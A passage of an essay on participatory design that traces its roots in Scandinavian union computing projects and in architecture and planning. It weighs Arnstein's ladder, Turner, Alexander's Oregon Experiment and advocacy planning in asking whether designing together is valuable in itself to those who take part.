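# Participatory design and the value of the design process to those who take part

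## What participatory design is and where it came from

In participatory design, the people who will use or live with the result take part in designing it. Designers and planners have used it for software, hospital equipment, housing and city districts, sometimes under names such as co-design or co-operative design. Its defenders usually argue that it produces better results. Some also hold that designing together is good for the people who do it, though that claim is harder to state precisely.

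A city that wants to turn an empty lot into a public square for a neighbourhood could design it in several ways. It could hire a landscape architect who visits the lot a few times, draws a plan, oversees the building work and hands the finished square to the residents. The architect could also start by sending residents a tick-box questionnaire about trees, benches and playground equipment, and draw the plan after reading their answers. Or the architect and a group of residents could meet over several months. They would walk the lot together, argue about whether they want room for a market or a quiet place to sit, move cardboard trees around a model, and settle on a layout that the architect turns into working drawings.

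Only the version with the months of meetings counts as participatory design, because the residents help make the design. The questionnaire gives the architect information, perhaps very good information, but the architect still does the designing. Collecting people's preferences for someone else to use in a design is elicitation. The definition depends on who does the designing, so it does not settle which method is better. An architect who works alone may care a great deal about the residents and may even produce the best square of the three. Van der Velden and Mörtberg (2015), in *Participatory Design and Design for Values*, similarly say that the future users of a design take part as co-designers.

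Residents can help define the problem (such as whether the neighbourhood needs a square or a safer road crossing), propose ideas, choose among the proposals, help build the square, and revise it once people have started using it. A process may open only some of these stages to residents.

Bratteteig and Wagner, in *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD* (2014), divide design in nearly the same way and examine who shared in which parts of three projects they had worked on. In one, nurses and designers each ranked the functions they wanted in a hospital computer system and then met to negotiate. The nurses' first choice was support for the meeting at which one shift reports to the next. The designers found this technically unexciting but agreed to it once they understood why it mattered. Another project made a tool for severely ill children to report their symptoms before seeing a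 doctor. Healthy schoolchildren stood in for the sick ones and produced drawings and stories, but the adults later chose which ideas to keep from the drawings and video recordings, without the children present. The third project developed a mixed-reality tool for discussing city sites. The project leader had set the overall vision in advance, and engineers made most of the technical decisions.

Bratteteig and Wagner conclude that users have the most scope in producing options and judging results, and the least in technical making. They also think the result can be participatory even if users don't share in every step. That seems right about the result, since the symptom tool gives sick children more of a voice with their doctors. But the children who drew for it had no say in which drawings were kept, which matters when judging what taking part was worth to them.

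### The union projects and the revolt against the plan

Much of the practice comes from Scandinavian workplaces. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, date the first union project to January 1971, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union set out to understand the computer systems that employers were bringing into its members' factories. Ehn, a researcher on two of the later projects, recounts in *Scandinavian Design* how the original plan failed. Researchers were to study some planning systems, survey the union's goals and formulate demands, with local unions as reference groups, but the union people found that they could not apply the findings to their daily work. The project then reversed the roles, with local unions at four workplaces picking the problems. Groups of members met at least twice a week with researchers assisting them, and what the members learned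 and did themselves came to matter more than a research report. A local agreement followed in 1974 and a national one in April 1975. The national agreement required management to tell shop stewards about new computer systems, in language a non-specialist could understand, before putting its decisions into effect.

A case from the Swedish DEMOS project (1975–1979) shows that people can be included in a design project without having a say in what problem it addresses. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, the State Railway wanted to introduce a computer system that would prescribe repair work in steps as small as removing a cotter pin. Each of management's project groups included at least one union representative. According to Ehn, the representatives could join in technical discussions, but how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda. The union then set up its own fourteen-member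 investigation group, advised by the DEMOS researchers, which concluded that the system had to stop until management and the union agreed on its design and use. Management officially accepted this. Repair workers then drafted an alternative in which every worker would learn the whole repair cycle and the teams would plan their own work.

These projects mostly reacted to technology that vendors had already designed. UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s, tried to design something new. Researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked together on a computer system for laying out newspaper pages. The researchers began with diagrams of information flows, which the graphic workers found too abstract. Models worked better. *Co-operative Design* (2000), by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, lists wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus, which let the workers make up a page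 and show what they needed instead of describing it. The group produced a requirements specification (a document stating what the software must do) for a Swedish manufacturer, and several newspapers tested a pilot version, but the manufacturer then ran short of capital and the system never went into regular use. Bødker and colleagues, all former members of the project, count the methods and the workers' new knowledge as its main results. They may well be right, although people tend to say this about projects whose product failed. Bjerknes and Bratteteig are more critical. They think UTOPIA served one skilled craft at the expense of others in the same trade, including the women who typed in the journalists' copy.

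The other origin of participatory design is in architecture and city planning, where critics objected to plans made by experts. In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning*, Davidoff (1965) objected that in American cities a single public agency drew up one comprehensive plan, which the public could only accept or reject. He argued that what a city should become is a question of values, which technical study cannot answer. He wanted the groups affected by a plan, especially organisations of poor families, to have their own plans, with professional planners to argue for them as a lawyer argues for a client. This would end the agency's monopoly on planning, but it would not by itself make the clients designers, because the advocate's main job was still to plan on their behalf.

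The Italian architect Giancarlo De Carlo went further. Charitonidou (2021) recounts in *Revisiting Giancarlo De Carlo's Participatory Design Approach* that he wanted to turn planning from an authoritarian act into a process. He treated use as a phase of design, because people who live in a building judge it and change it. He tried this at Terni between 1969 and 1974, on a new housing estate for steelworkers. Before anyone drew a house, he put on an exhibition of housing schemes from other countries, so that the workers and their families could imagine something other than what the market usually sold. The exhibition probably both widened their choice and let an architect train their taste. Builders completed only 250 of the 840 planned homes. The project's sociologist, Domenico De Masi, later judged that the scheme had been good for five or six hundred people and very bad for 3,500 workers.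 Other architects in those years, including John Turner and Christopher Alexander, also argued for handing decisions about building to the people who live with the buildings.

The field has since spread well beyond factories and housing estates. The *Routledge International Handbook of Contemporary Participatory Design* (Smith, Loi and colleagues, 2025) describes peoples and groups on several continents who help create their everyday technologies and practices.

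### Arnstein's ladder

By the late 1960s, American officials used the word "participation" for a wide range of practices. Sherry Arnstein, who had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, had seen many of these practices change nothing. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Arnstein sorted them into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the end product.

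| Rung | What citizens have | One of Arnstein's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | A neighbourhood council signs for a new service centre that only refers people to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Activities that aim to correct the citizens themselves | A father complains that his baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home; the local agency invites him to child-care sessions |
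| 3. Informing | News of what officials intend, with no channel for an answer | In Providence, an official's jargon wears down residents who ask why a white district gets four playgrounds and a black one two |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that they will count | Attitude surveys, public hearings, neighbourhood meetings |
| 5. Placation | Some influence as advisers, while officials keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor residents sit on a board where others hold the majority |
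| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share in planning and decisions | In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation holds five of eleven policy seats and can block plans until the city has settled differences with it |
| 7. Delegated power | The dominant say over a particular plan | In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation receives $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant to hire its own planners |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | In Harlem, a community board runs a metal foundry |

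Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. She admits that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the citizens nor the officials form a single bloc.

The questionnaire about the square belongs on rung 4, and Arnstein gives a good reason to distrust it. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing their other options and had guessed that they were more likely to get something small. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. In a survey, whoever writes the questions frames the problem.

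The months of meetings are harder to place on the ladder. If the city council can shelve the residents' layout without giving a reason, the residents are on rung 5. If the council must negotiate until both sides agree, they are on rung 6. We can't tell how much power residents had just from knowing that they shared in the drawing, so it helps to ask about each separately.

### What taking part is worth

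Arnstein opens her article by joking that participation is like spinach, which nobody opposes in principle "because it is good for you". Her subject is power, so she ranks participation by how much power citizens have over the result and leaves aside whether taking part is good for them. Residents of two neighbourhoods could each run a whole project, which she would rank as citizen control in both cases, yet one group might finish the year as friends and the other exhausted and barely on speaking terms. Arnstein does call participation without power "empty and frustrating", so she recognises that the experience matters to those taking part, but her scale doesn't measure it.

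*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has because of what it leads to. Suppose a resident mentions at one of the meetings that the corner by the school is windy, and the architect moves the benches. The meeting has instrumental value because it led to a better square. It also has instrumental value if two neighbours who met there later take turns minding each other's children. *Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. Many people think friendship has this kind of value. Someone who believes that planning the square together has final value thinks it would have been worth something even if the benches had never moved and the neighbours had never spoken again.

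*Process value* overlaps with the other two. Two squares could be identical down to the last paving stone, even though residents designed one with an architect and an architect handed over the other complete. Process value is how much better or worse it is for a participant that the square came about through a process they took part in, with the square itself held fixed. The better benches don't count, because both squares have them. The shared childcare does count, although its source was only instrumentally valuable, and so does any final value that taking part may have. Process value can also be negative, since some residents would rather have had the forty evenings they spent in a cold school hall to themselves.

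The usual defences of participatory design do not distinguish between these. Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite three reasons that two Scandinavian researchers gave in 1977: designers build on better knowledge, users form realistic expectations and resist less, and employees exercise a right to share in decisions that affect their work. The first two are instrumental. The third appeals to a right, but people can have a right to do something without being better off for doing it. Van der Velden and Mörtberg write that the process is as important as the product, but one benefit they claim for the process, that the product will be more likely to represent its users' values, is also instrumental. Ehn comes closest to claiming final value for participation, because he counts democratic participation and the growth of skill among the ends of design, alongside productivity and quality. But a project can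 adopt something as an end because it serves a larger one, and for Ehn the larger end is democracy at work.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig also write that if an organisation will not carry out what the users have designed, the process becomes "a nice experiment for those who participated", and its democratic ideals an illusion. They meant the phrase dismissively. Whether the participants gained anything of value from the experiment is a separate question, and the subject of this report.

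People can also help design things much less tangible than a square, such as AI systems. To *specify an AI system* is to decide what it should do and aim at. Developers write some of these decisions down as rules, such as that a chatbot should refuse to help build weapons. Other decisions are made through the choice of training data, people's ratings of which answers are better, and the measures of success that developers try to raise. Much of an AI system's specification is therefore not set out in a document that anyone could read, as the requirements of UTOPIA's graphic workers were, and the people who supply the ratings may not know that they are helping to specify the system.

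## Planning as a shared activity and planning as a service

People want some jobs done without wanting to take part in them. A household that pays someone to empty its septic tank loses nothing by not doing the work itself. But a choir member who sent a better singer in her place would miss what she joined for. Planning the square on the empty lot could be like either. If it is only a service, like emptying the tank, the residents should give the work to whoever will produce the best square for the least money and trouble. If it is also a shared activity, like singing in a choir, they may have reason to do it themselves, and an architect who hands over a finished square has taken that activity from them, whether or not they wanted to give it up.

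The English architect John Turner, who worked in the squatter settlements of Peru from the late 1950s, drew a similar distinction between two senses of the word "housing". Places Journal's *Housing Agency* recounts his essay "Housing as a Verb" (1972), in which the noun means the dwellings produced and the verb means what people do when they house themselves or one another. Turner also claimed that year that when dwellers control the main decisions about their housing, "both this process and the environment produced" are good for them.

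Another architect, Christopher Alexander, kept these claims apart. Alexander, Silverstein and colleagues (1975), in *The Oregon Experiment*, gave two reasons for letting people design the buildings they use. One is that participation is "inherently good", since it brings people together and gives them a feeling for a world that they have helped to make. The other is that the users of a building know more about their needs than anyone else, so what they design tends to suit them better. The reason about needs loses its force if an architect happens to guess those needs correctly. The reason about participation might not, and it suggests an argument that neither Turner nor Alexander quite sets out:

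1. Designing one's surroundings exercises creative and practical abilities.
2. Exercising those abilities together with others is good for people.
3. A plan that arrives complete takes away the occasion to exercise them.
4. So people who receive such a plan lack something that they would have had if they had designed it themselves, even if the plan is just as good.

The conclusion is about the people, not the plan, so the argument could be sound even if an architect found nothing wrong with the finished square.

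### What the users designed at Oregon

People can't exercise a talent for design that they don't have. Alexander and colleagues expected critics to say that lay designers would produce chaos, and they replied that lay people have designed almost all the places humans have lived in, including many that architects now like to photograph. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the villagers who built those places usually had local building habits to draw on, which a chemistry professor in Oregon lacked. Alexander and colleagues accepted that a group of designers needs shared principles, and tried to supply them as "patterns". Each pattern describes a recurring problem, the situations in which it arises, and the general features that any solution should have.

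The University of Oregon gave Alexander's group a chance to try this out. *The Oregon Experiment after Twenty Years* (Bryant, 1991) describes how students in 1970 occupied the administration building and blocked a street through the campus until the street was permanently closed. The administration first responded with force, but changed its approach after the National Guard shot and killed four students during a protest at Kent State University in Ohio. By the end of the year it had hired Alexander's group as consultants, and in 1974, after some pilot projects, it formally adopted their scheme.

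Alexander and colleagues wanted the university to do without a master plan, because people who live on a campus can see from a map of its future that others have already made most of the decisions. Any group of users could propose a building project, and the university would consider funding only projects that users had proposed. A design team of users would then finish the schematic design (the rough layout of the building) before any architect or builder took a major part. The university would treat the team's hours as a legitimate part of their work. Planning staff would supply the patterns and other help.

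Departments submitted their priorities, a campus committee weighed them, and each project that won money got its own team of faculty, students and staff, who might include janitors and maintenance workers. According to Bryant, the team designed the building with professional architects rather than only advising. Students and teachers in the art department designed and built a foundry. The patterns also helped people raise awkward questions, such as why professors, who move around the campus all day, had offices with windows while secretaries sat all day in interior rooms without them.

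That question shows an ordinary person using the kind of judgement that designers use. A secretary who asks it, and then helps to move a wall on the drawing so that her room gets a window, has found a problem that the professionals had stopped noticing and worked out a solution. A member of the design team who attends six meetings and approves whatever the architect brings uses much less of this judgement. Designing exercises creative and practical abilities, and lay people have enough of these to make a start, but how much any one person exercises them depends on what that person gets to do.

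Bryant also thinks the buildings improved. He praises how the users arranged the departments in a large, $45 million group of science buildings, but his only comparison is with the university's previous buildings, which he disliked. The users also made mistakes. One hall ended up without a public entrance because high-security quarters for research animals took the entrance's place late in the design.

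After twenty years, most students had never heard of the experiment and did not know that they could propose a project. About 20,000 people used the campus, and few of them ever sat on a design team. Students who were not on the team for a new laboratory received a finished design, just as they would have if an architect had drawn it alone. The same is true for most users of a building "designed by its users". They may benefit from the better fit, and perhaps from knowing that people like themselves drew the plan, but the argument that participation is valuable because it exercises people's abilities does not apply to them.

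By 1994 little remained of the scheme as Alexander and colleagues had written it. They had asked for a yearly "diagnosis", in which staff and users would map which spaces on campus worked, and for yearly public hearings to revise the patterns. Bryant (1994) found that both had lapsed, which the campus planners attributed to a lack of resources. The campus planning committee could only advise the university's president, and donors and administrators had taken some projects out of the process, including a research park that many people on campus opposed. Bryant, a partisan of Alexander's, blames the administration for nearly all of this, but he also reports that people who served on design teams were usually satisfied and glad to be involved, and that many found the experience "in some way, profound". The scheme survived longest as an activity that a few people enjoyed, while the administration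 kept control of the campus as a whole.

### Whether designing together is good for people

Turner (1976), in *Housing by People*, reports that every self-builder he had spoken to stressed pride, self-respect or delight in creating something, however hard the work had been. He also cites William Grindley's study of 121 people in the Boston suburbs who had built their own houses or organised the building. About 70 per cent emphasised motives other than money. Some of those motives, such as style and quality, concern the finished house, but others, such as the desire to build or simply knowing how, concern the activity of building.

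This evidence is encouraging but rather weak. The Boston builders had chosen to build, and people who disliked the work or ran out of money partway through were less likely to be among them. People who have spent two years of weekends on a house also have reasons to tell a visitor that it was worth it. Most of the builders were households building for themselves, so their answers provide little evidence for the claim that it is good to exercise these abilities *with others*.

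John Dewey is the obvious philosophical source for the idea that planning together has value for those who take part. In "Creative Democracy" (1939), he held that democracy is a way for individuals to live and only secondarily a set of institutions. People who live this way work through disagreements together, because hearing how others see things enriches their own experience. Dewey even held that particular results ultimately matter for what they contribute to people's continuing experience. On that view, residents who argue over whether a square needs a market or a quiet corner are already getting some of what democracy is for, before anything is built.

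Dewey called this a faith, which seems the right word. He had in mind people who cooperate under decent conditions, and he did not claim that every committee enriches its members. One at the University of Oregon probably didn't. In 1991 the university asked Alexander to come back and help design student housing that the state had ordered it to build. The university chose to clear the site by demolishing hundreds of old low-rent flats, and then put some of the tenants on the design team. The tenants argued for the cheapest possible construction, hoping to keep their rents down. Alexander wanted buildings that would last a century, arguing that they would cost students very little once the university had paid off the loan, in about thirty years. He also wanted to make the flats slightly smaller, which the team resented, and the university eventually dismissed him.

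Bryant finds it "particularly frightening" that students on the team did not want better buildings. But a tenant who will move out within three years has good reason to care about the rent now, as Bryant partly admits, and Alexander and colleagues had promised that users would make all the decisions. Yet the tenants could not decide whether the university should pull down their homes. Their position was much like that of the union representatives at the locomotive repair shop in Örebro, who could discuss technical details while the main question stayed off the agenda. Bryant concludes that no project should have a design team unless the community has accepted it. The tenants argued about floor plans, costs and building materials, and so used the abilities that designing is supposed to exercise, but it is hard to see what good the meetings did them.

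Turner also warns that self-help in the do-it-yourself sense, and even building in groups, can leave people with less control over their lives, because it takes up their time and energy and makes it harder for them to move. A woman who works a ten-hour shift and then mixes cement until dark is exercising practical abilities, but she may be worse off for it. So the claim that such exercise is good for people needs qualifying. It is plausible for people who have some energy to spare, want to do the work, and can settle the questions that matter most to them.

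### What a finished plan takes away

Suppose the residents would have enjoyed designing the square and would have done it well, but the architect does it for them, leaving them forty free evenings. They could spend those evenings singing in a choir, playing on a football team or building a boat. All of these let people use their abilities with others, and some do so better than a planning meeting. If the residents take up one of them instead, it isn't clear that they have lost anything.

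One answer comes from Ivan Illich, a social critic and former priest who was a friend of Turner's and pressed him to write *Housing by People*. Illich argued in the 1970s that professions not only sell their skills but also gain the authority to define what people need. People then come to believe that they need someone with a licence for things they could once do themselves, such as teaching a child or tending the sick. Turner makes the same complaint about everyday life as a whole, saying that people have come to equate learning with schooling, health with hospitals, and housing with the number of units a large organisation can put up. If they are right, we should consider the architect's plan alongside the other activities in a person's life. The choir may also have a professional director, and the local football club may have become something people watch on television. Each service that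 professionals provide takes away one occasion for people to do something themselves, and a person could end up with almost none.

Turner quotes the anthropologist Edward Sapir, who wrote that modern people are "drayhorses" part of the time and "listless consumers" the rest. This doesn't describe everyone, but it helps to show who would lose most when others do the planning. A surgeon who plays the cello at weekends loses very little when someone else plans the square. A person who packs boxes to a scanner's instructions all day, and whose lease forbids her even to put up a shelf at home, has few other chances to make something and see it used. For her the planning meetings could be hard to replace. Illich's argument also has limits, which he did not always observe. Only activities worth doing oneself are worth protecting from professionals, and most people are glad they no longer have to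 pull their own teeth.

Another answer is that people's own surroundings are special. The residents will walk through the square for the next thirty years, long after a choir's concert would have ended. Alexander and colleagues ask whether people own the places they use "psychologically", meaning whether they feel that a place is theirs and that they may change it, and think that this feeling goes together with actual control. Turner similarly thinks that housing has its special meaning because it can meet the needs for shelter, for belonging to a society and for self-expression at the same time. Planning the square changes the place where the residents live, which building a boat would not do. This gives them some reason to prefer the square, though they probably need not all give it the same weight.

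A finished plan may not take away the occasion to take part, since residents can alter an estate after they move in. Turner mentions former squatters in Rio de Janeiro whom the authorities had moved into flats. They stopped paying rents they could not afford but kept improving the flats. Some put in parquet floors, partly, he thinks, to make themselves harder to evict. Their case fits De Carlo's idea that use is a phase of design. How much a complete plan leaves residents to do therefore depends on the rules that come with it. A square with movable chairs and a bed where anyone can plant something leaves people much more to do than one with bolted benches and a sign forbidding ball games.

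The same problem arises when users make the designs. Alexander and colleagues considered the objection that most students leave within five years, so the people using a building will soon not be those who designed it. They replied that a house built for one person tends to suit strangers better than a mass-produced house does. This may be true, but it concerns only how well the building turns out. A student who arrives in the sixth year, after the design is finished, still has no chance to take part in it.

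Another part of their scheme serves her much better. They wanted the campus to grow gradually through small projects and constant repair, mainly because small mistakes cost less and buildings can be adapted as their use changes. Bryant gives the proportions as roughly 1,000 small projects a year to 100 medium ones and 10 large. A campus that grows this way always has something left to design, so each new group of students would get a turn at designing. The university did not keep this up, and combined many of the small projects into large programmes. Anyone who thinks that designing is good for people probably has more reason to regret this than the loss of any single design team.

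### Turner's two houses

A premise of the argument is that the delivered plan is as good as the one people would have made themselves. Turner seldom assumed this, because he thought centrally planned housing was usually worse. His best-known pair of cases, from Mexico City, shows why.

In the case Turner calls the supportive shack, a young car painter had too little work because a run of wet seasons kept the paint from drying. He moved with his wife and three children into a shack of scrap materials in the back yard of a friend who was tied to the family as a godmother. She picked rags on the city dump and got him access to it. The family paid no rent. They shared the friend's water, washing facilities and electricity, lived close to work, shops and schools, and could leave at short notice if a job came up elsewhere. She offered them a room inside her house, but the painter declined in case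 it strained the friendship.

The oppressive house belonged to a mason in his fifties, who was ill, and his family. They had lived in a shanty town, where they sold goods to tourists and spent about 5 per cent of their income on housing and travel combined. When the government threatened to clear the shanty town, they pressed it to rehouse them, and it moved them into a modern house with proper services. Rent-purchase payments and utilities took 55 per cent of their income, and fares to work another 5 per cent. Their income had also fallen because they were not allowed to run their stall on the new estate, and Turner could not see how they would continue to afford food.

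The painter controlled how he lived and ended up with housing that suited him. The mason had a say in whether his family would get a new house, but not in where it stood or what it cost, and the house was ruining him. The comparison is powerful, but it supports an argument from results. An official who knew the painter's circumstances well enough could have assigned him the same shack on the same terms, and he would have been able to save just as much. Turner argues that officials almost never know this much, and that a family's priorities change faster than any office could follow. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the painter gained from the act of arranging things himself.

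His other evidence is similar. In Rochester, New York, a programme in which future owners chose and helped to repair their own houses spent an average of $10,974 on each, while a conventional programme in the same area spent $18,600. In St Louis, tenants of two decaying public housing projects went on rent strike for nine months in 1969 and later took over the management. The buildings themselves had not changed, so this case comes closer to holding the result fixed. But the tenants' organisations got the lifts working and kept the grounds in order, and crime dropped, so we can't tell how much of the tenants' satisfaction came from running the projects and how much from living in a better place.

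Turner does make one claim that holds the result fixed. He writes that people tolerate bad consequences roughly in proportion to their responsibility for the decisions that produced them. In his preface to Turner's book, the anarchist writer Colin Ward turns this into one of "Turner's laws", according to which faults in your own housing are "infinitely more tolerable" if you are responsible for them than if someone else is. Imagine two roofs that leak in the same place. A landlord's contractor built one, and the family who live under the other built it themselves. If the family mind their leak less than the landlord's tenants mind theirs, the process has made a difference to the family that does not depend on the roof, as process value requires.

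Turner offers the claim as common observation and did not measure it, though it is easy to believe. Some people may mind a flaw more when it is their own fault. A man who insisted on putting the stove by the window, for example, may be more annoyed on windy mornings than if his landlord had put it there. Tolerance can also do harm, since a family may live with damp and mould in a wall they built themselves when they would have made a landlord fix it. Responsibility also shrinks in a group. A resident who was outvoted on the flat roof is no more responsible for the leak than a stranger is, and she may mind it more. The claim works best for a household that built what it wanted, and would need considerable adjustment to apply to thirty neighbours planning a square.

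### Planning on someone's behalf

Better representation does not by itself make planning a shared activity, because a neighbourhood could get an excellent plan from its advocate planner and still have done little of the planning. Davidoff did want the advocate's clients to learn the reasons behind a proposal and answer it in the technical language of planners, and he expected the advocate to help them clarify their own ideas.

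Marie Kennedy, who practised advocacy planning in Boston and later taught there, came to think its main weakness was that planners did the work for people instead of with them. She credits advocates with admitting that every plan serves somebody's interests and with bringing professional help to people who could not pay for it. But once the social movements of the 1960s had faded, little kept the advocates answerable to the neighbourhoods, and funders measured success by the number of houses built. Well-meaning planners found it quicker to decide what was best and do it themselves. Kennedy prefers what she calls transformative planning, in which the planner helps people do the work, and she would judge a project partly by how many of them went from having plans made for them to making the plans.

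Her example is the Dudley Street Neighborhood Initiative, a residents' organisation in a part of Boston that had lost half its housing to arson and abandonment in under ten years. The organisation won the right to take over vacant land there. The mayor wanted something to show before an election, and the city set a deadline for starting on new houses. The staff rushed to meet it and stopped organising residents. When the director saw that the staff were now running everything, he halted the housing work until residents were involved again, and the city accepted the delay. In a smaller example, a teenager named John Barros asked to paint a mural on one of the organisation's buildings. The staff suggested he bring in other young people from the neighbourhood to design and paint it. He had expected the job to take a few weeks or months, but it took a year and a half.

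Eighteen months is a very long time to wait for a mural if it is only a service, but the staff evidently thought it was something else as well. Kennedy defends the delay mostly by its results. Several of the young painters went on to organise a youth committee, Barros later became the organisation's director, and after twenty years nobody had sprayed graffiti on the mural. Kennedy believes more generally that a good project leaves a community better able to carry out the next one. These benefits of the process outlast the mural, and some of them went to the painters, but a sceptic could reply that a well-run leadership course might have produced them faster.

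Kennedy's criticism also needs limits. A family whose street the city plans to demolish next month needs someone to stop the demolition, and they would be foolish to turn down a good advocate because they had not drafted the objection themselves. Kennedy does not want everyone to become a planner, either. In a longer version of her article, published by Planners Network, she describes recently homeless women who enrolled at her college and led a large survey of homeless women in Massachusetts. They presented the recommendations to the state legislature, and the state changed some of its rules on shelters and on who gets housing. The university had training and contacts that the women lacked, and the women chose what to recommend. They could not easily have done the work alone, but it was more than a service to them. Much good participatory design is probably mixed in this way.

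### The freedom not to build

Praise for self-help housing can suit a government that does not want to provide housing itself. In the late 1970s Rod Burgess, a Marxist critic of Turner, argued that self-help benefits employers and the state, because workers who build their own homes in unpaid hours can get by on lower wages and the state avoids the cost of public housing. On this view, Turner had taken what poor people do because they have no choice and presented it as freedom.

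Ward had answered a version of this charge before Burgess published it. He denied that Turner wanted the poor of the world to become do-it-yourself builders, and pointed out that Turner wrote of "design, construction or management". On Ward's reading, Turner wanted dwellers to be in control, whether or not they did the building themselves. Turner himself writes that being obliged to build your own house could be as oppressive as being forbidden to, and that freedom to build includes freedom not to have to. He thinks governments build and manage houses badly, and should instead make sure that people can get land, credit and materials, which no neighbourhood can secure for itself.

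This answers the charge that Turner wanted governments to do nothing, but not the worry about what they would do with his ideas. In Peru the state built 5,476 houses between 1949 and 1956, less than one per cent of the housing shortage, while at least 50,000 families found some solution of their own. A finance minister could read those figures as a case for giving the families land and credit, or as a sign that they were managing well on their own. From the 1970s the World Bank and other institutions paid for schemes that gave people a small plot with secure tenure and plumbing, and helped them find cheap materials for a house. Turner never fully endorsed their methods. Places Journal reports that the development experts mostly took from him the idea that such schemes would save money, and left out the residents' part in making decisions. Critics like Burgess were right to expect that, even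 if they were wrong about what Turner had asked for.

The reply about control also changes the argument for designing together. A family who freely hire a builder and leave the work to him control their housing, but they exercise no creative or practical ability beyond choosing him. If control is what matters, they have lost nothing. Even if exercising those abilities is what matters, and they have missed something, it would be strange to make them take part for their own good. Turner wants both control and creative work, but people can have one without the other. A resident who could have joined the design team but went to choir practice is in a different position from one whom nobody asked, although both receive a finished square. The second resident had the choice made for her, and if she would have enjoyed the work and done it well, she also lost the chance to do it.

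## What people can gain from designing together

If nobody asked a resident to help plan the square, she may have missed several different benefits. She might have used an eye for layout that her job never calls for, or learned to read a drainage plan. She might have had a say in where the gate went. The other participants might have come to take her opinions seriously, and one or two might have become her friends. Years later, she might have been fond of a bench because she had argued for it.

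People who praise "the value of the process" usually mean some mixture of these benefits. They are worth separating because a project can provide one while ruining another, and different mistakes destroy different benefits.

### Exercising and showing one's abilities

Elster's *Self-Realization in Work and Politics* (1986) explains why it might be good for people to do things that take skill or judgement and to have others see the results. Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, takes from Marx the idea that a good life is one of active self-realization rather than passive consumption. Self-realization means developing one's powers and using them in a form that others can observe. Consumption, in his broad sense, includes watching a play as well as buying a coat. Understanding Society's *Institutional designs for progressive reform* (2013) cites two of his examples, mastering the piano and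 eating tuna.

Elster argues that people tend to get less from a pleasure of consumption the more often they repeat it, whereas a pianist who keeps practising gets more, because she can play better pieces. This only works if the task suits the person. Noughts and crosses soon bores everyone, and juggling chainsaws doesn't suit people with slow reflexes. Elster had seen chainsaw jugglers at Venice Beach in Los Angeles, and he mentions them partly to show that self-realization need not be useful to anybody. He also thinks that people can find self-realization in politics, for instance by arguing a case in an assembly.

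When planning a square, choosing between two shades of paving is too easy to be interesting, and calculating the drainage is too hard for most residents. The tasks that suit them are in between, such as working out where market stalls could stand so that a delivery van can still turn round. Elster's point about repetition also counts against the single-evening workshop. A resident who comes only once spends the evening learning what the symbols on the plan mean and leaves before the work becomes interesting.

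In *Marx and Self-Realization*, Mobasser answers eight objections that Elster raised to Marx's ideal. One is that people have to choose between developing one ability deeply and developing many. Design groups create a further difficulty because they tend to make that choice for their members. The resident who draws well soon does all the drawing. This is efficient and probably good for her, but someone else who had hoped to try drawing doesn't get the chance.

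People can benefit from using and showing their abilities even when they gain almost none of the other goods. A retired draughtsman might take badly planned flats from estate agents' advertisements, redraw them so that the bathroom no longer opens off the kitchen, and pin up the results for his wife to see. Nobody will build them, he learned the skills forty years ago, he has no influence over the flats, and he later throws the drawings away. He would lose the benefit of using and showing his abilities if the puzzles became too easy or too hard, or if software solved them for him.

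### Learning

People learn from a process if they know, understand or can do something afterwards that they didn't or couldn't before. A draughtsman can exercise his skill without learning anything. A resident who attends planning meetings all winter, never speaking or being asked what she thinks, may learn to read a site plan and find out why the council's maintenance budget rules out a fountain, even though she has designed nothing.

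In *Participatory Design and Design for Values*, Van der Velden and Mörtberg list mutual learning, in which designers and users teach each other, among the field's guiding principles. John Stuart Mill made a more ambitious claim in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), that taking part in common decisions makes people better citizens. He thought that people who serve on juries or in parish offices have to weigh interests other than their own and come to feel that they belong to the public. Carole Pateman extended this argument to the workplace in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that people learn to participate by participating, and that most adults would get their best practice at work, where they spend their days and usually take orders from others.

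Pateman's main evidence was a five-country survey that Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba published in 1963. People who had a say in decisions at work were more likely to believe that they could influence their government. But confident people may also speak up more at work, or get jobs in which managers consult them, so we can't tell from the survey which came first.

Juries offer a better test, because chance largely decides whether a juror gets to deliberate to the end. In 2002 John Gastil, Pierre Deess and Phil Weiser matched court records from one county in Washington State with voting records. They found that people who served on criminal juries that reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than those whose jury deadlocked, whose trial ended early, or who were only alternates. This supports Mill, who used juries as one of his examples, although voting more often is a limited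 kind of education.

Other evidence is less supportive. Edward Greenberg studied plywood mills in the American north-west that their workers owned and ran. He found that members tended to think like small proprietors and showed little of the wider public spirit that Pateman's argument would lead one to expect. Jane Mansbridge, who had spent years studying town meetings and other small democracies, wrote in 1995 that she believed from experience that participation made people better citizens, but that neither she nor anyone else could prove it.

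The kind of participation may explain some of the difference. Crittenden (1987), in *Individualism Reconsidered*, argues that participation can help people develop only if it consists of dialogue, in which they take up one another's positions and try to explain them as well as attack them. Jurors who have to agree on a verdict do something like this, but a mill owner can vote on the year's dividend without it. Residents probably learn less about one another by filling in cards at separate tables than by having to settle on one layout. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, worries that in politics generally such benefits come only to people who are trying to achieve something else.

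### How the Norwegian union redefined its results

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' project shows how easily participants in a well-meant project can end up learning very little. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped create the programming language Simula, ran the research. He had seen companies use Simula to plan work in ways that mostly made it worse for employees, and in 1967 he offered to help the unions build up knowledge of their own. The project's original plan left the investigating to researchers, and Nygaard recalls in *How many basic choices do we really make?* that everyone liked it when he presented it in the spring of 1971.

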